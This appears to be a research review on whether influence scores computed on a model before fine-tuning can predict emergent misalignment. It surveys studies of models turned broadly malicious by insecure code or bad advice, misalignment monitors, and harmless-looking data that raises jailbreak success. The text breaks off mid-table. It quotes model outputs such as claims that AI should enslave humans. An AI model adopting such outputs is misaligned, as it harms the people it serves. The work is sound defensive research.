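# Base-model gradients and training-trajectory influence as predictors of emergent misalignment

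## What an example's influence is, and when in training it can be measured

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a language model shows after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. The model then gives malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to those examples. Reading the examples does not show which of them caused this, so some researchers have turned to training data attribution, a family of methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular model behaviour.

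Many of these methods use gradients, which depend on the model's parameters when they are computed. Fine-tuning changes those parameters, so an estimate of an example's influence made before fine-tuning may disagree with one made afterwards. This would matter in practice because only the earlier estimate is available in time to keep a bad example out of the run.

### The insecure-code result

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect by accident when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to answer coding requests with insecure code (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user in these examples never asked for insecure code and the assistant never warned about it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one item, which has nothing to do with violence, politics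 or AI. In it, a program should send requests only to addresses under a company's own domain, but the pattern it checks them against contains an unescaped dot. That dot matches any character, so an attacker's look-alike domain passes.

The team then asked the model open questions that didn't involve code, about how to make a quick buck, what it would wish for and what to do when bored. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the journal version of the work, reports that after training on 6,000 coding tasks, the model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

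Fine-tuning of any kind can disturb a model, so a model trained on insecure code should be compared with one trained on similar tasks with secure answers. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) notes in its summary of the original finding that this control did not show emergent misalignment. Something about the insecurity of the code was therefore responsible, not just training on code. The original team also found no emergent misalignment in a second control, in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data does misbehave when the test prompts contain cues from the training prompts.

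Here "base model" means the model as it stands just before the narrow fine-tuning, and "pretrained-only model" means a model that has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. Most writing on language models uses "base model" for the second kind, as Betley and colleagues do on a slide about such models. Li and colleagues also use it for chat models, because the narrow fine-tuning starts from them. GPT-4o, for example, was already a finished chat model when the insecure-code training began. Insecure code misaligned pretrained-only models too. With a prompt format that cast the model as an assistant, about 58% of answers were misaligned, against under 3% after secure code.

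### What one training step does

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts the example's answer, and it is low when the model gives the right words high probability. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A fine-tuning step computes the gradient on one example or a small batch and moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step of training.

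Many experiments on emergent misalignment use LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* as a way to adapt large models with less compute and memory. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and trains only two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to the original. B starts at zero, so the product is also zero and training begins exactly at the base model.

Measuring what caused a behaviour requires a query, which is a differentiable function of the model's weights that represents the behaviour. A misalignment rate can't serve as the query because it comes from counting the answers that a judge marks as bad, and a count has no usable gradient. Reddy and colleagues instead use the loss on harmful answers that the fine-tuned model gave. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, sample ten answers to each test question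 and weight each answer's gradient by the difference between its alignment score and the average for that question. The weighting cancels what all the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, and leaves what distinguishes the misaligned ones. Below, a lower query loss means the model is more disposed to give the harmful answers.

Suppose the current weights are w, the query loss is q(w), and the loss on a training example z is ℓ(w, z). A step of size η on z gives new weights

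w′ = w − η ∇ℓ(w, z),

where ∇ stands for the gradient. For a small step, the change in the query loss is close to its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

q(w′) ≈ q(w) + ∇q(w) · (w′ − w).

Substituting the first line into the second gives

q(w) − q(w′) ≈ η ∇q(w) · ∇ℓ(w, z).

A training step on z lowers the query loss by about η times the dot product of the two gradients (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The step makes the harmful answers more likely if the gradients point the same way and less likely if they point in opposite directions.

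Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived the rule in this form and checked it on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. So the approximation is good over a single step, at least for plain gradient descent on a small network. Other optimisers, including Adam, which is common in language-model training, move the weights differently, so the formula needs adjusting for them.

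Both gradients depend on the current weights, so an example's influence can change sign during training. Suppose a model has a single weight w, the query loss is (w − 1)², and the example's loss is (w − 3)². The query loss is lowest at w = 1 and the example's loss at w = 3. At w = 0 the gradients are −2 and −6, their product is 12, and a gradient step on the example with learning rate 0.01 lowers the query loss by about 0.12. At w = 2 the gradients are 2 and −2, their product is −4, and the same kind of step raises the query loss by about 0.04. Each influence score is correct for the weights at which it was measured, but a score from the start of this run has the wrong sign for the later part.

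LoRA is a less artificial case. While B is zero, changing A has no effect on the model's output, so the gradient of every entry of A is exactly zero for every example. After the first step, B is no longer zero and changes to A affect the output. A score computed on the LoRA weights before fine-tuning therefore leaves out A, one of the two matrices that fine-tuning will update.

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) splits the dot product for language models into two parts. These are the model's output error, which is the gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual next word, and a kernel, a matrix that sets how strongly a correction on one text carries over to another. The error on a training example shrinks as the model learns it, but sources differ on how much the kernel changes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports, from an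 experiment with handwritten digits, that the similarity of examples in gradient space stays relatively stable throughout training. Ren and colleagues argue that over longer horizons, updates change the geometry that determines how later examples affect the model. Both could be right, for different lengths and kinds of training. It matters which case applies to a short fine-tuning run that changes the character of a model's behaviour, and such a run might resemble either.

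### Before, after, or along the way

A base-model score uses only the weights from before fine-tuning, so computing it requires no training, just one gradient for the query and one for each candidate example. However, the query needs harmful answers to the test questions, which the base model hardly ever gives, so somebody has to write them or take them from a model that has already become misaligned.

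A final-checkpoint score uses only the weights after fine-tuning, so it requires one finished run. By then the model produces its own misaligned answers, so the query is easy to build. Influence functions are usually final-checkpoint scores, and they estimate how a trained model would change if one example had counted slightly more in training (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A checkpoint-summed score requires a run with checkpoints saved along the way. Pruthi and colleagues' TracIn applies the one-step rule at each saved checkpoint and adds up the results. The computation grows with the number of checkpoints, and if misalignment sets in abruptly, widely spaced checkpoints may miss the part of training when it does.

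*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes gradient-based estimators as comparing gradients "either throughout or at the end of training", which leaves out comparing them only at the start. Anyone who wants to screen data with a base-model score therefore also has to argue that the gradients at the start are a good enough substitute for the gradients during the steps that produce the misalignment.

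### How to check a score

For a dataset whose bad and good examples are known, the AUC of a score is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores above a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance level, and a value well below 0.5 means the score tends to rank good examples above bad ones. Reddy and colleagues compute the AUC on the original 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matched secure ones.

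Rank correlation suits outcomes that vary by degree. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each value with its rank and measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical through 0 for unrelated to −1 for reversed. Li and colleagues measured how far test prompts lie from the fine-tuning data inside the base model, and how evil the fine-tuned model's answers to those prompts were. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, so answers to more distant prompts tended to be less evil. Their result ranks test prompts, however, whereas an influence score has to rank training examples.

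Neither number shows that a score has found causes. That requires a retraining test, in which one removes the examples that the score picks out, or keeps only those, trains again from the same starting point, and measures the change in behaviour. Removing one example at a time would be the purest version, but it takes many training runs to give a reliable result. Two runs on identical data already differ because of random initial values and data order, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that this randomness makes single removals a noisy measure unless one averages over many runs. To test just 50 removals on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs, because each of 50 random seeds required one run on the full data and 50 runs with one example missing. Near-duplicates are also a problem because, as Pruthi and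 colleagues point out, deleting one of two copies may change nothing even when the pair matters a great deal.

Researchers therefore mostly remove examples in groups. In the standard benchmark, they draw many random subsets of the training data, train on each, and compute the rank correlation between the outcomes predicted from a score and the actual outcomes. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated how much random variation between runs lowers the measured correlation. If λ is the ratio of noise to real differences between subsets, and R is the number of runs per subset, ordinary correlation is divided by √(1 + λ/R). They estimated λ at 3.43 for one image classifier, so a perfect score would show a correlation of only about 0.48 with one run per subset, and 0.77 with five. Their two language tasks were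 much less noisy. Still, when a retraining test uses few runs, a weak correlation may be due more to noise in the test than to errors in the score.

### Separating and ranking

Telling bad examples from good ones is easily confused with ranking the bad examples by how much misalignment each causes. AUC over a mixed dataset measures only the first. If a score gives every bad example a random number between 1 and 2, and every good example a random number between 0 and 1, its AUC is 1, but it contains no information about which bad examples do the most harm. A score could also rank the bad examples correctly but scatter the good ones evenly among them.

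Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores, computed on the fine-tuned model, with WildGuard, a classifier that rates an example by its content, not its effect on training. On a dataset of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad half almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence scores worked at least as well as filtering by WildGuard, and the team reports that it worked better.

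The contrast is sharper when every example is bad, because there are no good examples to separate from the bad ones. A model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and removing a random fifth of the data barely changed that. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. Each figure comes from 12 training runs, with four initialisations and three data orders, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. However, WildGuard may be a weak baseline, because its developers did not calibrate its probabilities for grading one piece of bad advice against another. Paulo and colleagues also suspect that a better harmfulness baseline exists.

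## When misalignment appears during fine-tuning

Gradients taken at the start of fine-tuning might be a fair guide to the whole run if the model moved evenly from good behaviour to bad, but a worse one if it changed in kind partway through. It therefore matters when the onset occurs, meaning the first checkpoint at which broad misalignment is measurable, and whether there is a transition, meaning a relatively short stretch of training in which behaviour changes sharply. Researchers have found fast changes on some datasets, but the timing depends heavily on the data, and some of the apparent suddenness comes from how they measure misalignment.

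### Insecure code: the skill comes first

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code for comparison. Their test has 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A model counts as misaligned if its insecure copy scores significantly lower than its secure copy.

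By this standard, only 2 of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three more did with one seed. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last "safe" checkpoint, meaning the last one at which the two copies did not differ significantly. They also measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then, based on how secure its code was on held-out tasks. Each run lasted about 40 steps, with 128 examples per step.

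| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Skill learned by then | Final alignment gap (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100.0% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 2.06 |

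On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill at the last safe step. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment emerges late, from training that continues after the model has more or less learned the task. This is late relative to learning the skill, but it can be early in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1, which ended with the largest gaps, was last safe at step 8, a fifth of the way through the run and after about 1,000 examples. With seed 100, its gap stayed near zero until then and widened sharply afterwards.

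These dates are approximate. A checkpoint counts as "safe" if the difference had a p-value of at least 0.05, so a small gap can go unnoticed. Because each date depends on the latest safe checkpoint, one noisy reading near the end of a run can also make the date later. If the dates mainly reflected how easy the gap was to detect, the runs with the largest final gaps should have the earliest dates. The two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs fit this pattern, but DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has the third-largest gap and the latest date. The paper gives the spacing as 5 steps, but every date in the table is a multiple of 4.

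Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, followed one model more closely. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure and insecure code with five seeds and tested it every 10 steps. Besides counting misaligned answers, they recorded the log-probability that the model gave to misaligned choices. This changed quickly at first in both sets of runs, which then parted after about 40 steps. The insecure runs kept rising steadily, while the secure runs levelled off or fell. (Steps in the two studies need not correspond, since a step covers however many examples are in a batch.)

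The two sets diverged in coding skill before step 40, so in both studies the skill appeared before misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, also reports that scores on a test for code vulnerabilities rose above their baseline before scores on the broader tests did. The findings differ on how cleanly the two stages separate. Betley and colleagues found that the skill kept improving while misalignment grew, and they doubt that stopping early would prevent misalignment. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the model had hardly any of the skill left to learn.

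### Medical advice and maths

Models become misaligned later in training on insecure code than on reckless medical advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 open models on the medical advice, all of them became misaligned. The last safe step for eleven of them was between 1 and 4, much earlier than for code, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. On average, 38.6% of the total drop in training loss had occurred by the last safe step. This figure isn't comparable with the 93% for code, which measures skill rather than loss.

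This may be partly because the sentence test covers harm and safety, which are also at issue in reckless medical advice. Some of the early misalignment could therefore be the trained behaviour itself. Only 7 of the 12 models got significantly worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common falsehoods that is further from the training data. Three of those were still safe at step 32 or later.

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) report the finest-grained timing in *Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits throughout Model Training*, an ICLR workshop paper. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and maths data, each in a normal, a mildly wrong and a strongly wrong version, and evaluated the model every 2 steps. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and "evil" (actively intending to harm or manipulate).

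In runs on incorrect medical data, evil behaviour appeared at steps 14 to 16, which the paper reports as within the first 3–4% of training. By step 20, the evil score was 31 on the mild version of the data and 47 on the strong one. Runs on clean data stayed near zero. This is probably the best behavioural evidence for an abrupt change, because the score, a weighted average with no cut-off, went from barely measurable to very high in two or three checkpoints. But each condition was run only once. Coherence on the evil test also dropped by 25% in the medical runs, so the model's answers were becoming more confused as well as more malicious.

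On maths data, the onset came at steps 160 to 186, more than ten times later. Even then, the evil score stayed below 0.75%, so the trait hardly developed. Hallucination did rise, to above 60.

Hallucination came first in the medical runs too, rising from step 2. Park, Chauhan and Liu put its lead over evil behaviour at 18 to 22 checkpoints, but this conflicts with their other numbers, since 18 checkpoints are 36 steps and evil behaviour had appeared by step 16. Hallucination still seems to have come first, though it's unclear by how much. Their conference abstract describes misalignment as evolving gradually, with detectable precursors, which is fair for the whole set of traits. Someone tracking only evil behaviour, however, would see a jump at step 14, even though the model had been changing since step 2.

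### Reports of a phase transition

Turner and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported a stronger result, a phase transition in the weights themselves. They used rank-1 LoRA, the smallest version, in which each trained addition to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises their finding as the model learning the directions for misalignment over a narrow window of training steps. It also describes Arnold and Lörch's (2025) finding that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) peaked. Schreiber and Goldstein add that, in Arnold and Lörch's analysis, alignment made up only about 3% of the total behavioural shift and degraded last, after style and persona.

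If Arnold and Lörch are right, the steps that push the weights hardest come before the misbehaviour is visible. Anyone who computed influence only around the visible onset would then be looking at the wrong steps. (Theories of why learning might happen in phases are a separate matter.)

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also with the two kinds of advice swapped. To detect a turn in the weights at each training step, they took the LoRA vectors from 5 steps earlier and 5 steps later, subtracted the current vector from both, and computed the cosine similarity of the two differences. A value of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and +1 means they have reversed direction.

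The only spike occurred around step 200 of the first phase and did not coincide with a change in the misalignment rate. The later phases had only irregular oscillations, whether the model was getting better or worse. Gradient norms did not reliably match behaviour either.

This weakens the case for a general signature of misalignment in the weights but doesn't refute the original report. Rao and colleagues tested one model, mostly on one dataset. According to their captions, the spike at step 200 comes from a rank-1 run, while the misalignment rates they compare it with come from a rank-32 run. The two runs could easily change at different times.

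Rao and colleagues' finding about answer length is a stronger reason not to infer a deep change from a fast one. A misaligned model seemed to recover after 40 good examples and was then hard to misalign again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned again, so the original change was mostly a response to a superficial feature of the data.

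### Movement inside the model

Behaviour is an indirect measure of what fine-tuning has done to a model. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's activations under system prompts that express a trait with those under prompts that contradict it. This gave them a direction in activation space for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction.

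They then fitted a regression for each language model to predict the misalignment rate from these seven numbers, and raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%. They fitted the regressions on four datasets and tested them on three others, using four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The alarm was correct on 98.1% of 468 held-out checkpoints. It missed 4 of the 217 whose measured misalignment rate exceeded 6%, and gave 5 false alarms.

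The internal shift is measurable, and its pattern across the seven traits distinguished bad fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. The size of the shift alone would not be enough to tell them apart. In one comparison, Llama moved 72% as far when trained on harmless sports advice as on dangerous sports advice, yet the harmless advice produced almost no misalignment in any of the four models.

The alarm's timing was less impressive than its accuracy. In 24 runs that became misaligned, it came at the same checkpoint as the behaviour in 16, earlier in 4 and later in 4. With checkpoints 10 steps apart, the results show no sign of a long hidden build-up before misalignment suddenly appears. The internal drift accumulated over roughly 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 when Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights, so the same process can look gradual or abrupt depending on the training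 method.

One stress test bears directly on whether a misaligned model differs in kind from a clean one. A monitor calibrated on runs that started from clean models failed on runs that started from an already misaligned one, and recalibrating it did not make it as reliable as it was on the clean runs. Perhaps the same movement means something different once a model is misaligned. A more mundane explanation is that the monitor measures distance from the starting point, and a model that starts out misaligned has less far to move.

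Schreiber and Goldstein have evidence that some models change before they visibly misbehave. They took models stopped at a safe checkpoint and gave them system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the version trained on secure code. Much of the change was therefore already in place by the last safe step, although ordinary prompts did not reveal it. The measured onset for this model is partly the point at which an existing change becomes visible. For DeepSeek-V3.1, most of the change seems to come later. Under an "evil" prompt, its early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%.

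### How a threshold can make a change look sudden

Many studies count an answer as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100. This cutoff can make a steady decline in scores look like a sudden jump in misalignment. Suppose the scores of a model's answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and the average falls at a constant rate from 90 to 30 over 40 steps. The share of answers below 30 is about 0.1% at step 10, 2% at step 20, 16% at step 30 and 50% at step 40. A graph of the misalignment rate would seem to show an onset at step 20, even though the average score fell no faster there than at any other step.

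Real judges make this worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that its judge used only about ten different scores, so a rate with a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. The paper therefore uses a continuous measure, the difference in log-probability between a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question. This measure is also differentiable, so it can serve as a query for influence scores. The choice of questions also matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with almost the same overall misalignment rate can differ greatly in which bad behaviours they show. Two such models could therefore have different onsets on any one of those behaviours.

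A cut-off in the judge's score can't explain every rapid rise, because Schreiber and Goldstein's gap and Park, Chauhan and Liu's evil score both use the full range of scores and still rose quickly in some runs. Even without a cut-off, the choice of scale affects how sudden a rise looks. Betley and colleagues found a steady rise in the log-probability of misaligned choices, which means the probability itself grew exponentially. If a harmful answer starts with a probability of 0.01% and doubles every 5 steps, it reaches 1.3% after 35 steps and 20% after 55. Someone sampling a hundred answers at each checkpoint would see almost no harmful answers for most of that time, and then a rapid increase.

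Influence scores usually measure changes in log-probability, because the loss on an answer is its negative log-probability. A surge in the number of bad answers is therefore weak evidence that the gradients have changed. A smooth curve doesn't show that the gradients have stayed the same either, because the log-probability of harmful answers could rise at a constant rate while the examples responsible for the rise changed completely.

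### Can training loss fall without misalignment?

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* whether a model can learn narrow bad data just as well but end up less misaligned. In most of their model-dataset combinations, misalignment grew as training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules (29, according to the abstract), hoping that some would lead to a different solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower loss was also better aligned.

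With 24 test questions, some pairs differed by up to 19 points out of 100 in the hoped-for direction. With 200 or more questions, the largest difference shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. None of the schedules gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss.

This is compatible with the 93% figure, even though Schreiber and Goldstein have models that learned nearly the whole task without becoming misaligned, for three reasons. First, a checkpoint from early in a run normally has a higher training loss than the finished model, and Zhang and colleagues' curves predict better alignment at higher loss. Second, the 93% measures skill at writing insecure code. That score stops improving once the model reliably writes flawed code, whereas the loss can keep falling as the model assigns more probability to the exact wording. Third, financial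 advice is closer to medical advice than to code, and on medical advice Schreiber and Goldstein's models all became misaligned well before the loss had completed 90% of its fall.

So the two sets of results are compatible, but they cast doubt on Schreiber and Goldstein's interpretation that misalignment comes from training past the point of convergence. If the loss on the insecure code was still falling after the last safe step, the model was still learning from the data and may have become misaligned in the process. Comparing the loss at the last safe step with the final loss in those seven runs would be a simple way to check whether it was still falling.

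Training loss is an unreliable warning sign across datasets. Nghiem and colleagues found that a monitor based only on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. Within one model and dataset, lower loss tends to go with more misalignment, but the same loss on different datasets can correspond to very different levels of misalignment.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared a general solution, where the model becomes misaligned everywhere, with a narrow one, where it gives bad advice only in the domain it was trained on. According to Zhang and colleagues, the result was that the general solution is much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. This may explain why learning bad financial advice can make a model bad in general. A more efficient solution gives a lower loss for the same size of weight change, and a more stable one has a loss that rises less when the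 weights are disturbed. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a related finding, that gradient descent finds steeper, lower-loss paths by adjusting persona vectors than by learning the narrow behaviour. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits.

A small example shows how steepness could favour the general solution. Suppose two perpendicular directions in the weights both lower the training loss, a general one with slope 3 and a narrow one with slope 1. A gradient step moves the weights three times as far in the general direction as in the narrow one, and the general movement produces nine-tenths of the fall in loss.

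Efficiency and stability don't settle when misalignment appears, because they compare two possible sets of final weights and reveal little about how training reaches them. If the loss fell most steeply in the general direction from the first step, broad misalignment should start growing immediately, though perhaps too weakly to notice until later. Alternatively, the model could learn the narrow skill first and move towards the general solution only when the narrow one became hard to improve. Both routes can lead to the same weights and show the same late onset. But a gradient taken on the base model would point towards the general solution in the first case, and might not point towards it at all in the second.

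## The case for measuring on the base model

The gradients at the start of fine-tuning should often be a fair guide to the rest of the run. Fine-tuning usually starts from a model that can already do most of what the training data requires, so the weights don't have to move far, and gradients change little over a short distance. However, the best practical results for this approach concern a model's willingness to answer harmful requests, which is different from emergent misalignment.

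### What has to stay the same

The one-step rule gives an example's influence at a single step. Adding it up over every step that uses example z gives the example's total influence:

I(z) = Σ ηₜ ∇q(wₜ) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z),

where wₜ and ηₜ are the weights and the step size at step t. The base-model score uses the starting weights w₀ instead:

S(z) = ∇q(w₀) · ∇ℓ(w₀, z).

If neither gradient changed during training, and every example had the same total step size, I(z) would be S(z) times a constant. Screening uses only the ranking, so it requires only that I(z) is greater than I(z′) whenever S(z) is greater than S(z′). The ranking stays the same if all the dot products shrink by half, or if two examples swap order for a few steps without reversing the order of their totals.

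Researchers call training "lazy" when the model behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The outputs change, but the gradient of each output with respect to the weights stays the same. This fixes the kernel in the dot product but not the output errors, so even perfectly lazy training can violate the condition. In the earlier one-weight example, the output is the weight itself, so the model is exactly linear. The influence still changed sign because the weight overshot the query's target.

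Language models are less exposed to this problem because the error on each word keeps its sign. The model always gives the right word too little probability and every other word too much. But models learn some examples faster than others, which can change how the examples rank. Suppose example A starts with a dot product of 10 that halves at each visit, and example B starts with one of 6 that falls by a tenth at each visit. After three visits, A's total is 17.5 and B's is 16.3. After four, A's is 18.8 and B's is 20.6. This matters less in a run that visits each example only once, although training on one example still reduces the error on similar ones.

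### Is fine-tuning lazy?

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, with 16 or 64 examples per label. A run counted as lazy if the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight of the 14 tasks met both criteria consistently. But the second criterion was generous, because it allowed an average relative change of up to 2, enough for some entries of the kernel to change sign.

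Their theory explains why some tasks pass. If a very wide model can already nearly solve a task when the prompt presents it naturally, fine-tuning needs only a slight adjustment. Most of the tasks that failed had awkward prompts. In one case, sorting news by topic, the starting gradients were good enough to solve the task, but the run with the Adam optimiser wasn't lazy. Malladi and colleagues suspect the best-performing learning rate was too large, which would mean that laziness depends on the training settings as well as the data.

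By this reasoning, insecure code is a mixed case. Most of an insecure answer is ordinary code that a chat model already predicts well, which should favour lazy training. Malicious answers to everyday questions are much further from what the model would say before fine-tuning.

LoRA raises a separate worry, because one of its two matrices, A, has no gradient at the start. Malladi and colleagues prove that this matters little when ordinary fine-tuning is lazy and the LoRA rank is large enough. The gradient for the other matrix, B, is a random projection of the gradient for the full weights, and random projections roughly preserve dot products. Because the proof needs a large enough rank, it is less reassuring for the rank-1 adapters used in some studies of emergent misalignment.

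Researchers can also push fine-tuning towards the lazy regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, again using RoBERTa-base. They prove a bound on how far the model can then drift from its linear approximation, assuming squared loss and plain gradient descent. On a sentiment task, a moderate penalty reduced how far the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34 and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But the gap between the model's outputs and those of its linear approximation fell only from 2.79 to 2.30, so a small movement in the weights is weak evidence that training was lazy.

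There is less evidence for larger models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a test of lazy behaviour on LLaMA-3-8B, in support of a theory about training through a single token position. The RoBERTa results come from classifying film reviews, which is very different from turning a helpful assistant into a malicious one, so they are better evidence that lazy behaviour is possible than that it occurs in emergent misalignment.

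### How a transition could break the condition

A sudden rise in bad answers may come from a threshold in the measurement, so it doesn't necessarily break the condition. The condition fails if the transition changes which examples push the model towards misalignment, and the change lasts long enough to reverse their total influence over training.

In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it generalises to new data. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that the delay occurs because the network first fits the data as well as it can with its initial features, and only later learns new features that generalise. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the later phase as much slower, with a significant reorganisation of what the network has learned. This resembles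 the insecure-code runs, in which the coding skill came first and misalignment followed. If the resemblance is more than superficial, base-model gradients would reflect how the model learns to write insecure code but not how it becomes malicious. However, the evidence for the grokking account comes from small networks, and the account applies only when the initial features suit the task poorly.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, raise an objection that applies even without a transition. They argue that safety depends on a small number of directions in the weights, and that harmless fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to them. The curvature of the training loss then bends the path towards those directions, so a score based on the starting gradients would miss almost all of the effect. Under their assumptions, movement along the sensitive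 directions grows at least with the square of training time early on, and the loss of safety with the fourth power. If both grew at exactly those rates, doubling the length of training would multiply the movement by four and the loss of safety by 16.

I think this objection is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the query. Springer and colleagues define safety as the average log-probability of ideal responses, and their main derivation assumes that the starting model is already optimal by this measure. The gradient of the measure is then zero at the start, so no training example can have a first-order effect on it. The loss on a particular harmful answer generally has a nonzero gradient at the same point, because the starting model gives that answer a low probability and some small change to the weights would raise it. A score that uses harmful answers as its query can therefore detect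 first-order effects that a score based on their measure would miss, though whether it detects enough is an empirical question.

### Finding harmless-looking examples that weaken safety

He, Xia and Henderson (*What is in Your Safe Data?*, 2024) gave the first strong evidence for this kind of score. Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary instructions can make it more willing to answer harmful requests, and they wanted to know which examples were responsible. They computed all their gradients on Llama-2-7B-Chat before fine-tuning it, so their score is a base-model score.

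They started with 10 requests for help with illegal activities, and paired each one with a harmful answer and with safe answers. For each pair, they computed the gradient of the loss on the first 10 tokens of the answer, since a model usually shows by then whether it will refuse. They averaged these into a harmful gradient, g_harm, and a safe one, g_safe. The score of a candidate example z with gradient g(z) is

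score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe.

They also scaled the gradients to equal norm, because the raw ones favoured short examples. Subtracting the safe term should cancel whatever the harmful and safe answers have in common, such as the topic of the request.

They then fine-tuned the model on either the 100 highest-scoring or the 100 lowest-scoring examples from two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, after filtering out harmful content. The attack success rate is the share of 520 harmful requests that the model answered helpfully, averaged over five runs.

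| Dataset | Score | Top 100 | Bottom 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful term only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca | Two-sided | 66.5% | 3.8% | 13.0% |
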